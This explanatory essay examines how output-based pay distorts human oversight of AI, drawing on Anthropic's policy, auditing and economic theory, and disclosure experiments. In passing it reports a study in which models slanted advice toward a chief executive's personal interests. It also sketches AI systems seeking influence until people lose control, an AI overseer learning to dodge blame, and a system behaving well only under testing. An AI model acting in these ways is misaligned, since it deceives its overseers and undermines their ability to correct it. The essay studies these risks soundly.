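# Conflicts of interest when AI overseers profit from the systems they supervise

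## Who oversees AI systems and how they are paid

Developers test AI models before releasing them, outside evaluators examine the models for dangerous abilities, and professionals such as doctors and lawyers approve or reject what the models produce. Most of these overseers earn money from the activity they check. A developer's safety staff may hold the developer's shares, an evaluator may depend on the developer's fees, and a professional collects a fee for work that an AI drafted. Overseers paid this way can lose income if they stop a system. How far such pay distorts oversight and which safeguards limit the damage are old questions in auditing, medicine and trust law, but fairly new ones for AI.

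Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a well-documented example. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, staff write a Risk Report on the company's models for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment or further development goes ahead. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, can therefore hold a model back, and he also owns a large stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, put his holding at about 240.6 million shares, including some options and stock units. These are worth roughly $14.2 billion at $58.90 a share, the price investors paid in the private funding round of spring 2026. If halting a major model lowered the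 share price by one per cent, he would lose about $140 million on paper.

Knowing an executive's stake in his company is not enough to predict his decisions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or a large part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission, but he is the chief executive describing his own company. A pause in releases is harder to dismiss. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic (2026) had already stated, in the log of changes to its policy, that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit. Still, one pause does not show how the shares affect an executive's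 decisions, because nobody can observe when the same executive would have paused without them.

### Overseers, output-based pay and conflicts of interest

An overseer is a person or institution with authority to check, correct or stop an AI system, or to report on it. Researchers often use a narrower sense. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), for instance, usually uses "human oversight" to mean people reducing risks while a system runs, and "causal power" to mean their ability to step in and change what it does. Questions about pay need the wider sense because a board that approves a release months before anyone uses the model may have money at stake, and so may an evaluator who can only publish a finding.

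Pay can affect both an overseer's capability and the feasibility of intervening, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, treats separately. Capability covers authority, skill, an accurate picture of the situation, and willingness, meaning tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility. Feasibility includes the effort of intervening and the economic cost of the intervention or the delay. An overseer who shares in the revenue personally bears part of that economic cost, which probably also affects their willingness to intervene.

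Output-based pay rises with what the supervised party earns or produces. It includes revenue shares, equity and commissions, but not fixed salaries. A salaried overseer whose employer depends on one product for its income still has a reason to want that product to survive, but the overseer's potential loss is less direct. Halting a system can cut a commission the same day, while a salary falls only if the company shrinks or the overseer loses the job.

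A conflict of interest is a situation in which an overseer's own gain could bias a judgement owed to someone else, whether or not it does. This follows a definition from medicine in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), where an expert committee described a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a "secondary interest" will unduly influence professional judgement about a "primary interest". The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. The committee saw nothing wrong with wanting these things, within limits. It defended the usual focus on money because money is easier to measure and regulate, and did not claim that money corrupts more than ambition does.

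On this definition, the conflict exists from the day the overseer accepts the pay. People who are told they have a conflict often take it as an accusation, and reply that money would never sway them or that critics should look at their actual decisions. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, because professional work consists of many small judgements, and a serious attempt would invade privacy and take a great deal of time. Decisions are hard to judge too, because most of the people they affect lack the knowledge to do so, and those who have it may find out only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with a respectable reason for each option. Even a sincere denial is weak evidence, because people can be influenced without noticing it.

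Anthropic's policy allows the company to withhold parts of a Risk Report from the public, for example to protect trade secrets. If readers of the public version could not tell whether to agree with its conclusions, and the model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the policy requires a review by an outside body. Neither that body nor the people who carry out the review may hold a financial interest in Anthropic, but this restriction does not apply to the chief executive, who makes the final decision.

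The committee distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties collide, such as a doctor's duty to keep a contagious patient's confidence and the duty to protect people the patient might infect. AI developers face such dilemmas too. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This argument about duty may be right, but it also favours continued sales, so whoever weighs it faces a real dilemma while having a stake in one of the answers. As a safeguard, the policy requires the board and a separate body of trustees to also approve the Risk Report when a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

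### Three groups of overseers

Developers' staff and directors have the most power over an AI system, and they receive salaries and, commonly, equity. By Lichtenberg's count, seven Anthropic co-founders together hold roughly 10 per cent of the company. One of them, Chris Olah, leads interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. People who look for problems therefore receive output-based pay, as do the people who decide what to do about them.

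Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust's shares carry no economic rights, so the trustees gain nothing through them when revenue rises. Companies choose whether to adopt such arrangements. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but according to *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), it does not specify how independent the overseers must be. Several industry professionals in that study thought overseers might put business interests ahead of ethical concerns.

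Outside evaluators include non-profit groups, companies and government institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Governments fund some of them, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has between 21 and 50 people. Evaluators also need access to unreleased models and internal records, which developers grant voluntarily, so even an unpaid evaluator could lose future access after a critical finding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also largely control what evaluators examine, who does the testing and what is made public. Evaluators can seldom stop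 anything themselves, so their influence depends on what they report.

The remaining overseers are professionals who approve AI output. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), monitoring a system and intervening take expert judgement, so the role typically falls to people who know the field or specialists trained to detect AI failures. A radiologist who signs AI-drafted reports is an overseer in this sense, as is an accountant who approves AI-prepared tax returns. A radiologist paid per signed report who rejects a draft must forgo the fee or redo the work for the same money. These professionals can reject individual outputs but usually cannot switch off the system that produced them.

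| Overseers | Who pays | What the pay depends on | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff and boards | The developer | Continued employment; for equity, the company's value | Training, release and operation of a model |
| Outside evaluators | Developers, philanthropists, governments | Fees, grants and future access to models | Usually nothing directly; they report |
| Professionals who approve AI output | Clients, employers or the firm selling the service | Often the number of items they complete | The single item under review |

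### Leniency and extraction

Pay of this kind can lead to two failures with different victims. One is leniency, in which an overseer lets harmful activity continue because stopping it would cost the overseer money. Credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis is the familiar example. Kalkar and colleagues recount that banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and that a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency went to another. Securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities collapsed in value with the housing market.

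Extraction is the failure in which an overseer uses its authority to take value from the party it supervises. Guardianship provides the clearest examples. A court appoints a guardian to make decisions for an adult, called the ward, whom it has judged unable to make them. Some US states call a guardian of property a conservator. Guardians are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to use their power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. A guardian who controls a ward's savings and bills the ward for unnecessary visits is extracting.

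It is less obvious what extraction from an AI system would look like, since the system has no savings and its earnings already go to whoever sells its services. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) points to a possible form. It tested how eight frontier models from different laboratories advised on an investment, varying only two sentences of the instructions, which told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The results suggest that models acted specifically to serve the chief executive's personal incentives, even at the company's expense. The researchers worry that people will take such advice as objective. The supervisor gains from authority over the AI, but the company bears the loss, so the case only partly fits the definition. The experiment was also a simulation, with no real bonus at stake.

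The two failures call for different remedies. Having a public body instead of the developer choose the evaluator should reduce leniency, but this would not help a ward whose guardian overbills. The failures are also detected in different ways. Outsiders harmed by an overseer's leniency can complain or sue once they discover the harm, but a ward may be unable to do either. Any complaint from an AI system would have to go through the people who control it.

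### Evidence from other fields

Direct evidence on how pay affects AI oversight is scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations evaluating frontier AI for safety employ only a few hundred people full-time, and they note that evaluations almost always take place under confidential contracts. They decline to recommend an alternative way of paying auditors because evidence on the alternatives is also limited. Unlike AI, older fields have many similar cases, records of who paid whom, and sometimes an experiment that deliberately varied the pay.

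AI researchers already borrow from these fields. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the work of market regulators to groups of AI agents, and proposes separate overseer agents with no stake in the reward the others pursue. Kalkar and colleagues look to US drug regulation, where companies pay fees towards the review of their products and a public agency decides whether to approve them.

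The comparison has limits, though not all of them make AI harder to oversee. An overseer can alter an AI system, whereas an inspector cannot rebuild a factory overnight to pass the inspection and a guardian cannot rewrite a ward's memory. A developer can retrain a model, and in *Loyalty Capture*, two new sentences in a model's instructions were enough to tilt its advice. An overseer with that power can change the evidence of a fault without fixing it. AI systems can also be copied. A defect that a lenient overseer lets through is present in every copy, so one bad approval can do far more harm than one bad restaurant inspection. But identical copies also let a second evaluator repeat the first one's tests on the same system, which nobody can do with a patient or a ward.

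AI systems also work and change very fast. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to tie every finding to a particular version and setting. If an overseer's income depends on output, an hour of checking costs the overseer more when the system could have produced more in that hour. Studies of inspectors who visit a plant a few times a year may therefore understate the pressure on someone who supervises an AI system all day.

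The last difference matters mostly for extraction. A court can ask what a ward wants, or wanted before losing capacity, and compare a guardian's spending with the answer. An AI system has no settled interests that would allow the same comparison. People disagree about whether it has interests at all, and its developer shapes the preferences it expresses through training, so its apparent consent to an arrangement proves little. Guardianship records can show how people behave when they control the money of someone who cannot easily object, but not whether taking an AI system's earnings wrongs the system. This problem mostly does not arise with leniency, because the harm that a lenient overseer permits falls on people whose interests nobody disputes.

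## What economic theory predicts about paying a supervisor from output

Economists have a serious argument for giving a supervisor a share of the output. *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) considers teamwork such as lifting heavy cargo into a truck. The loaded truck does not show how hard each man lifted, so a man who slacks off gets all the benefit of resting but bears only part of the lost output. Someone could specialise in monitoring the team, but the monitor may slack off too. The paper proposes letting the monitor hire and dismiss the other members and keep the residual, which is the income left after they receive their agreed pay.

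Suppose a team produces $1,000 a day when someone watches it and $800 when nobody does, and its members are paid $700 a day in total. A monitor on a fixed wage earns the same either way. A monitor who keeps what remains after the members are paid earns $300 on a day spent watching and $100 otherwise, and will therefore watch the team as long as avoiding the effort is worth less than $200 a day to them.

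Paying a supervisor from output works because the supervisor shares the losses from poor monitoring, so it works much less well when the harm falls on outsiders. A factory owner has a strong reason to catch idle workers but less reason to catch a leak into the river. Overseeing AI involves both kinds of problem. A manager with a share of the revenue will want to fix a model that gives customers useless answers, because customers leave, but has less reason to fix one that helps customers defraud other people, because it may increase sales.

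A monitor can also be kept honest without being made the owner. The blog post *cheung on alchian and demsetz* (2015) retells a story about teams of men who hauled boats through fast water on the Yangtze River while an overseer whipped them. When an American passenger demanded that someone stop the brutality, the captain told her that nothing could be done, because the men owned the right to pull boats there and had hired the overseer themselves. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that the people who lose from bad work can choose the supervisor. With dangerous AI systems, many of the people who would lose are members of the public, who seldom get to choose the supervisor.

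### Unmeasured work, collusion and future fees

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and a reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may drill basic skills more and teach creative thinking less. If the employer cannot measure the neglected task, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when other results are measurable.

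This result seems to apply strongly to AI oversight. Revenue and running time are easy to measure, while a harm that an overseer prevented is hard to observe. Paying overseers from revenue would lead them to focus on keeping the system running, even if they would never knowingly approve a dangerous one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, which favours separating the people who run or sell a system from those who check it. Their model also supports restricting outside activities, especially where performance is hard to measure, because removing a competing incentive can take the place of a reward. A rule against overseers owning the developer's shares would be one such restriction.

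A supervisor might also strike a deal with the supervised party. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how favourable the worker's conditions are, and can hide it but not forge it. A worker who profits from the owner's ignorance will pay to have the proof hidden. To prevent this deal, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to hide it, which can make honest reporting expensive. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds an earlier deal, in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In this model, the owner can disregard the earlier deal if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply.

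Output-based pay can have the same effect as the bribe in these models, because an overseer who reports a serious fault loses a share of the revenue that they would have kept by staying silent. This requires no secret agreement, and the supervised AI system does not have to offer anything or even have money.

An overseer on a fixed fee can face similar pressure if the client decides whether to hire the overseer again. In *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation*, DeAngelo (1981) explained why auditors bid below cost for new clients. The first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn the business. An auditor might spend $90,000 on the first audit, charge $60,000, and then earn $10,000 above cost in each of the next three years. Ignoring interest, the auditor breaks even only by keeping the client for all three years, so reporting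 a serious problem after the first audit puts $30,000 of future profit at risk.

Other clients provide some protection, since an auditor with a reputation for leniency may lose them. If their future business is worth $3 million to the auditor, protecting the $30,000 is profitable only when the chance of losing the rest is below 1 per cent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats spreading fee income across clients as the key private safeguard. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) offers some evidence that reputation is important. It found that, among companies in possible distress, auditors were more likely to issue a formal warning about the survival of the larger ones, and it attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. An evaluator that specialises in frontier AI has less of this protection, because so few companies develop it that losing one client could remove a large part of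 the evaluator's income.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how to stop police and other enforcers from taking bribes. One of their methods was to pay enforcers a wage that does not depend on output and is high enough that they would fear dismissal. If a bribe is worth $10,000 and the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, the job has to be worth at least $50,000 more than the next best one to deter the enforcer. The government can recover the cost of the high wages by charging recruits an entrance fee.

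Their other method did tie pay to output. As Landes and Posner describe it in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974), private enforcers would catch offenders and keep the fines, but would pay the defendant's legal costs if they lost. Landes and Posner replied that this would lead to too much enforcement. Governments save money by combining high fines with a low chance of conviction. A $10,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters roughly as well as a certain fine of $1,000, and requires far fewer investigations. But private enforcers would collect $10,000 for every conviction and keep adding investigators until the profit disappeared. England relied on bounties and shared fines for centuries and gradually abandoned them in the nineteenth century.

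A monopoly on enforcement can produce the opposite problem. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* builds on an argument that an enforcer rewarded for each detection may avoid monitoring too intensively, because strong deterrence would reduce offences and therefore its revenue. An AI evaluator paid for each fault it finds might likewise report trivial faults when it has competitors and do little to prevent faults when it has none.

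### A model of the decision to halt

A small calculation can show how far pay shifts the point at which an overseer stops a system. Suppose that a run of an AI system earns V and causes harm H with probability p. The overseer receives a share s of the earnings and bears a share b of the harm, perhaps through fines, lost savings or a damaged career. Society should halt the run when the expected harm exceeds the earnings:

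pH > V, which means p > V/H

An overseer who considers only money halts when the expected personal loss exceeds the personal gain:

pbH > sV, which means p > (s/b)(V/H)

The overseer's threshold is therefore society's threshold multiplied by s/b. If a run earns $10 million and could cause $1 billion of harm, society should halt it at any risk above 1 per cent. An overseer who receives 1 per cent of the earnings (s) and bears 0.1 per cent of the harm (b) waits until the risk exceeds 10 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the overseer gains $100,000 by continuing and faces an expected personal loss of $50,000, while society gains $10 million and faces an expected loss of $50 million.

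| Share of earnings (s) | Share of harm (b) | Overseer halts when the risk exceeds | Compared with society's 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 10% | Too lenient |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | The same |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | The same |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | Halts at any risk |
| 1% | 0 | Never halts | Too lenient |
| 0 | 0 | No financial reason either way | Depends on other motives |

When s equals b, the overseer halts exactly when halting is best for society, however small the two shares are. A tiny stake can therefore distort the decision as badly as a large one if the ratio of s to b is the same, at least for an overseer who responds only to money. When s is zero and b is positive, the overseer gains nothing from the run and halts at any risk. It would halt at a risk of one in 100,000, even though the expected harm is only $10,000 and halting costs society $10 million.

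The uneven shares in the example can arise simply from owning stock. If the overseer owns 1 per cent of a company worth $100 million, including the $10 million from the run, and the harm bankrupts the company, the overseer loses $1 million. That is 1 per cent of the company's value but only 0.1 per cent of the $1 billion of harm, because shareholders cannot lose more than their stock is worth and most of the damage falls on other people. So equity can align an overseer's interests with the company's and still leave the overseer too lenient towards harm to people outside it.

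The model makes several strong assumptions:

- The overseer knows p, V and H, and decides alone.
- V captures everything society gains from the run.
- Halting loses all of V and prevents all of H.
- The overseer cares only about money, and values a small chance of a large loss at its average cost.

If a halt only delays earnings, the overseer and society both lose less from halting, and the ratio between their thresholds stays the same. An overseer who dreads a large loss will halt earlier than the formula predicts. Conscience has the same effect, but to lower the threshold from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the overseer would have to feel that letting the disaster happen was as bad as losing another $9 million. Many people would surely feel worse than that about a disaster they had foreseen. It is less clear that they would feel this way in advance, when the risk was 2 or 3 per cent and the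 warning signs might have innocent explanations.

The assumption that the overseer knows p is probably the least realistic. An overseer who wants the run to continue may underestimate the risk without noticing. Experiments with loan officers and inspectors test how pay affects such judgements.

### The cost of finding out

In practice an overseer usually has to do some work to learn the risk. Suppose the earnings and harm stay the same, but there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the system has a fault, and the harm is certain if it does and impossible if it doesn't. An investigation costs the overseer $20,000 in time and effort and always finds the fault if there is one.

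Society should want the investigation. Finding a fault prevents $1 billion of harm and costs $10 million in lost earnings, so looking is worth 0.5 per cent of $990 million, or $4.95 million. A salaried overseer with no share of the earnings or the harm has no financial reason to hide a fault, but also gains nothing by looking and saves $20,000 of effort by not looking. If money is the only motive, the overseer approves the system without investigating. Alchian and Demsetz wanted to solve this problem by making the monitor the owner.

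Adding a share of the earnings does not necessarily help. With the original shares of 1 per cent of the earnings and 0.1 per cent of the harm, finding a fault saves the overseer $1 million and costs $100,000. Since the chance of finding one is 0.5 per cent, the expected gain from looking is $4,500, well below the $20,000 cost. With 1 per cent of both the earnings and the harm, the expected gain is $49,500 and the overseer looks. With 0.1 per cent of both, it falls to $4,950 and the overseer does not look. Equal shares of any size would lead to the right decision about halting once the facts were known, but they must also be large enough to justify the cost of investigating.

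An overseer's equal shares of the earnings and the harm would have to reach about 0.4 per cent before the investigation paid for itself. The overseer would then stand to lose $4 million in a disaster, which few employees could pay. An overseer who bears some of the harm but receives none of the earnings can more easily halt the run without looking, which costs the overseer nothing, while the investigation costs $20,000. Heavy penalties for missed harm could therefore lead overseers to refuse everything instead of working carefully.

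An employer can avoid some of these problems by paying the overseer for the investigation itself. Suppose the overseer receives a fixed salary and a second inspector repeats 10 per cent of the investigations, a practice known as back-checking. If the second inspector can always tell when the overseer skipped the work, skipping stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds $200,000. Losing a well-paid job could be a penalty of that size, as in Becker and Stigler's first method. But the second inspector also needs a reason to look, and must be able to recognise poor work even when the system is sound.

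People often work carefully on a fixed salary out of pride, habit or concern for others. The model shows that a flat salary relies on those motives, or on someone checking the work, but it does not show that people will stop being careful. It also shows that an organisation that only removes output-based pay may make its supervisors less lenient without making them scrutinise more closely.

### How the form of the fee affects extraction

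The halting model concerns leniency. In extraction, the supervised party is the victim, and the form of the fee affects which kind of abuse is profitable.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of productive assets, workers paid by the piece may wear out a shared machine, because they gain from the extra output and someone else pays for the repairs. Workers who own the return on the asset itself may instead use it too cautiously or spend too much effort on its upkeep. The predictions below for hourly and flat fees extend this reasoning to an overseer, who shifts effort from work that doesn't add to the bill to work that does.

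| Form of fee | How the overseer earns more | Predicted extraction | What the overseer may neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income | The supervised party earns more | Overwork | Rest, maintenance and long-term condition |
| Share of assets | The supervised party keeps and accumulates more | Hoarding | Spending that would benefit the supervised party |
| Hourly fee | The overseer records more hours | Needless work | Quick or permanent solutions |
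| Flat fee per case | The overseer takes on more cases | Too many cases | Time and attention for each case |

Guardians face different incentives depending on how they are paid. A guardian who charges 1 per cent a year on a ward's $500,000 estate earns $5,000, and spending $40,000 of the estate on better care would lower that income by $400 a year. A guardian who charges $100 an hour has no such reason to limit spending, but gains $200 from a needless two-hour visit. A guardian paid a flat $2,000 a year per ward gains nothing from the needless visit, but can raise income from $40,000 to $160,000 by taking on 80 wards instead of 20, which leaves a quarter of the time for each.

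Each fee therefore calls for a different check. A court can compare the hours billed with the work a case required, or limit the number of cases, but limiting cases would not reduce hoarding. Combining fees may help a little by weakening each incentive, but the court would then have to look for more than one kind of abuse.

An overseer paid a share of an AI system's income would have a reason to keep the system working and to postpone tests or repairs that require a shutdown. Hoarding is possible only if someone holds assets on the system's behalf, such as a budget that an AI agent manages. An overseer paid by the hour could gain by making the system look as though it needed constant supervision. An owner or customer can lose money in each case, even if the system itself isn't wronged.

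### How far the theory applies to AI

In a principal-agent model, a principal delegates work to an agent whose interests differ from its own and whose actions are hard to observe. The agent may be able to keep an agency rent, a gain beyond what was needed to get the work done. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about AI from these models.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a scenario in which AI systems optimise poor proxies for what people want, and some seek influence, until people lose control of the future. Robin Hanson, an economist, read this as a prediction of extremely large agency rents. He argued that economists have studied agency problems extensively, and that anyone who thinks AI will be radically different has to make the case for it. Christiano does not think his scenario requires unusual rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents and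 later use the influence they had accumulated for purposes unrelated to their assigned work. Most principal-agent models don't cover this later use, because they only measure how much an agent can keep.

The models' results can also change sharply with small changes in the assumptions, and the models seldom include a principal who reasons less well than the agent. They typically assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, that courts can enforce the contract, and that the agent works for pay. Hanson dismissed the general complaint about assumptions because it could be made against any theory. He added that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists could include this in their models if it mattered. That reply seems fair for ordinary workplace surprises, but it is less convincing for an AI system whose dangerous abilities nobody has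 discovered, because a modeller would have to assume the actions that are in doubt.

Most of these objections concern the AI system as the agent. Human overseers are also agents, working for a developer, a client or the public, but they do work for pay, sign enforceable contracts and fear dismissal. The predictions about leniency should therefore apply to them about as well as to auditors. The predictions are less certain when the overseer is also an AI system.

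Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a designer who chooses how many AI agents to put on a task and how to reward them, then adds a supervisory AI agent that can measure their performance more accurately by spending more effort. Ray treats the supervisor as self-interested, so it also needs a reward for monitoring, which creates a second incentive problem. The best team size changes with conditions such as uncertainty, while the best incentives stay the same. Ray also finds it efficient to match the best supervisors with the best workers. These are mathematical results about agents that respond to rewards and penalties. Ray acknowledges that the model assumes identical agents and may not apply where other factors influence their behaviour.

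AI overseers could in principle avoid one limit of the halting model. A human can lose only so much money, which keeps b small even when the possible harm is enormous. A developer can train an AI overseer with a penalty of any size for missing a fault, because the penalty doesn't depend on the overseer having money. But a training penalty only shapes behaviour, and the overseer may learn something other than catching faults, such as how to avoid being blamed for them. Principal-agent models usually take the agent's goals as given, so they cannot predict what the overseer will learn.

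A very capable AI system also creates a problem for overseers whose pay gives them equal shares of the earnings and the harm. Suppose such an overseer should halt a run if the risk reaches 1 per cent. If the system behaves well during tests and the overseer estimates the risk at 0.5 per cent when it is really 5 per cent, the overseer will let the run continue, sincerely believing the risk is low enough.

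## Experiments on conflicted judgement and inspectors' pay

An overseer who approves a dangerous system may know about the danger and keep quiet, or may sincerely think the system is safe. Penalties can deter an overseer who knows, but are less likely to deter one who is mistaken. Experimenters can tell the two apart by asking for a second judgement in private and paying for its accuracy. Anyone who knows that their public judgement is biased can then earn money by giving an unbiased one in private.

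### Public and private judgements

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) used this method in a mock negotiation with 112 people in Pittsburgh. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an agent advising each of them. All four read the same information about the company. Besides advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as they could. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of that figure.

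On average, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups had a reason to correct any bias they knew about, so the gap suggests that they largely believed their own figures.

The experiment also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus a commission of 50 cents for every $1 million that the final price moved in their client's favour. The rest received $3 plus up to $10 that the client could award afterwards, to imitate an adviser hoping for repeat business. The form of pay did not significantly affect the private valuations. Even agents on the fixed fee favoured their clients, although they gained nothing by it.

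The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of commissions, because only 56 of the participants were agents, or about nine for each combination of role and pay. It is good evidence that working for one side biases people, but weak evidence about whether a commission makes the bias worse.

The agents had some idea that they were biased but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, when they were $4.2 million below the professors. Moore and colleagues repeated the negotiation with 112 people, paying every agent a fixed $9 and varying how well the agents knew their clients. The two sides' valuations again differed, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The gap did not differ significantly between agents who never met their clients and agents who spent a few minutes getting to know them. When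 offered a bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, 57 per cent of the agents took it, but only 25 per cent of the valuations were that close. A rule that overseers should step aside when they feel biased would probably miss many of the cases that matter.

Professional training may not remove the problem. In another experiment in the series, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous accounting cases, though nine later withdrew their answers. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time and the second 21 per cent. The difference is small, but the clients were imaginary and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, since the consent form was titled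 "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

A fixed fee may therefore not be enough for AI oversight. An outside evaluator who is paid the same whatever they find has no direct reason to favour the developer, but still works for the developer.

### Telling people about the conflict

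Professions often require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest so that the people being advised can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave those people worse off.

Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. They could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In half of these conflicted groups, a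 note in large bold type told the estimator how the adviser earned money.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
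| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure roughly doubled how much advisers exaggerated. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates, while those with a disclosed conflict went $7.10 above. Estimators became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the increase. The gap between the advice and their guesses grew by about $2.50, while the advice itself rose by $4. Their average guess was almost exactly right only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Their pay fell, but the drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

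The hidden conflict, however, hardly hurt the estimators. People tended to underestimate the jars' value, so moderate exaggeration by the advisers brought the estimators' guesses closer to the truth. To remove this effect, the researchers also measured errors against the average private estimate of advisers without a conflict. On that measure, the estimators' error rose from $3.41 without a conflict to $4.52 with a hidden one and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

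Disclosure backfired for two likely reasons. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount their advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments. Much of the exaggeration was probably deliberate, because conflicted advisers' private estimates were not significantly higher than those of the other advisers. In the negotiation experiments, however, private judgements shifted as well.

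People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In a separate test, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

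Disclosure can even make advice harder to refuse. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The Burden of Disclosure*) found that people who learned of a conflict could trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. According to Cain and Banker (*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, 2020), people also worry that refusing will look like an accusation, and the pressure falls when they can decline quietly.

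### Conflicts that advisers can avoid

In the coin-jar experiment, advisers could not turn down the conflicted pay. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether this mattered in *Nothing to Declare*. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled in. Advisees saw only nine of the dots, and earned $5 if their guess was within ten of the number filled in.

Disclosure backfired again when the conflict was unavoidable. In 97 pairs of advisers and advisees, the adviser earned $5 if the advisee guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. Advisers who had to disclose these payments gave advice that was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 for those who kept them secret. Only 13 per cent of advisees guessed correctly with disclosure, against about 27 per cent without it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

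Sah and Loewenstein then let another 101 advisers choose between $5 for an accurate guess and $10 for a guess at least 100 dots too high. The $10 offer was taken by 63 per cent of advisers when their choice would stay secret and 33 per cent when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 per cent. Advisers who turned down the $10 offer earned $1.79 on average, against $3.33 for those who took it, and most of those who turned it down gave an ethical reason.

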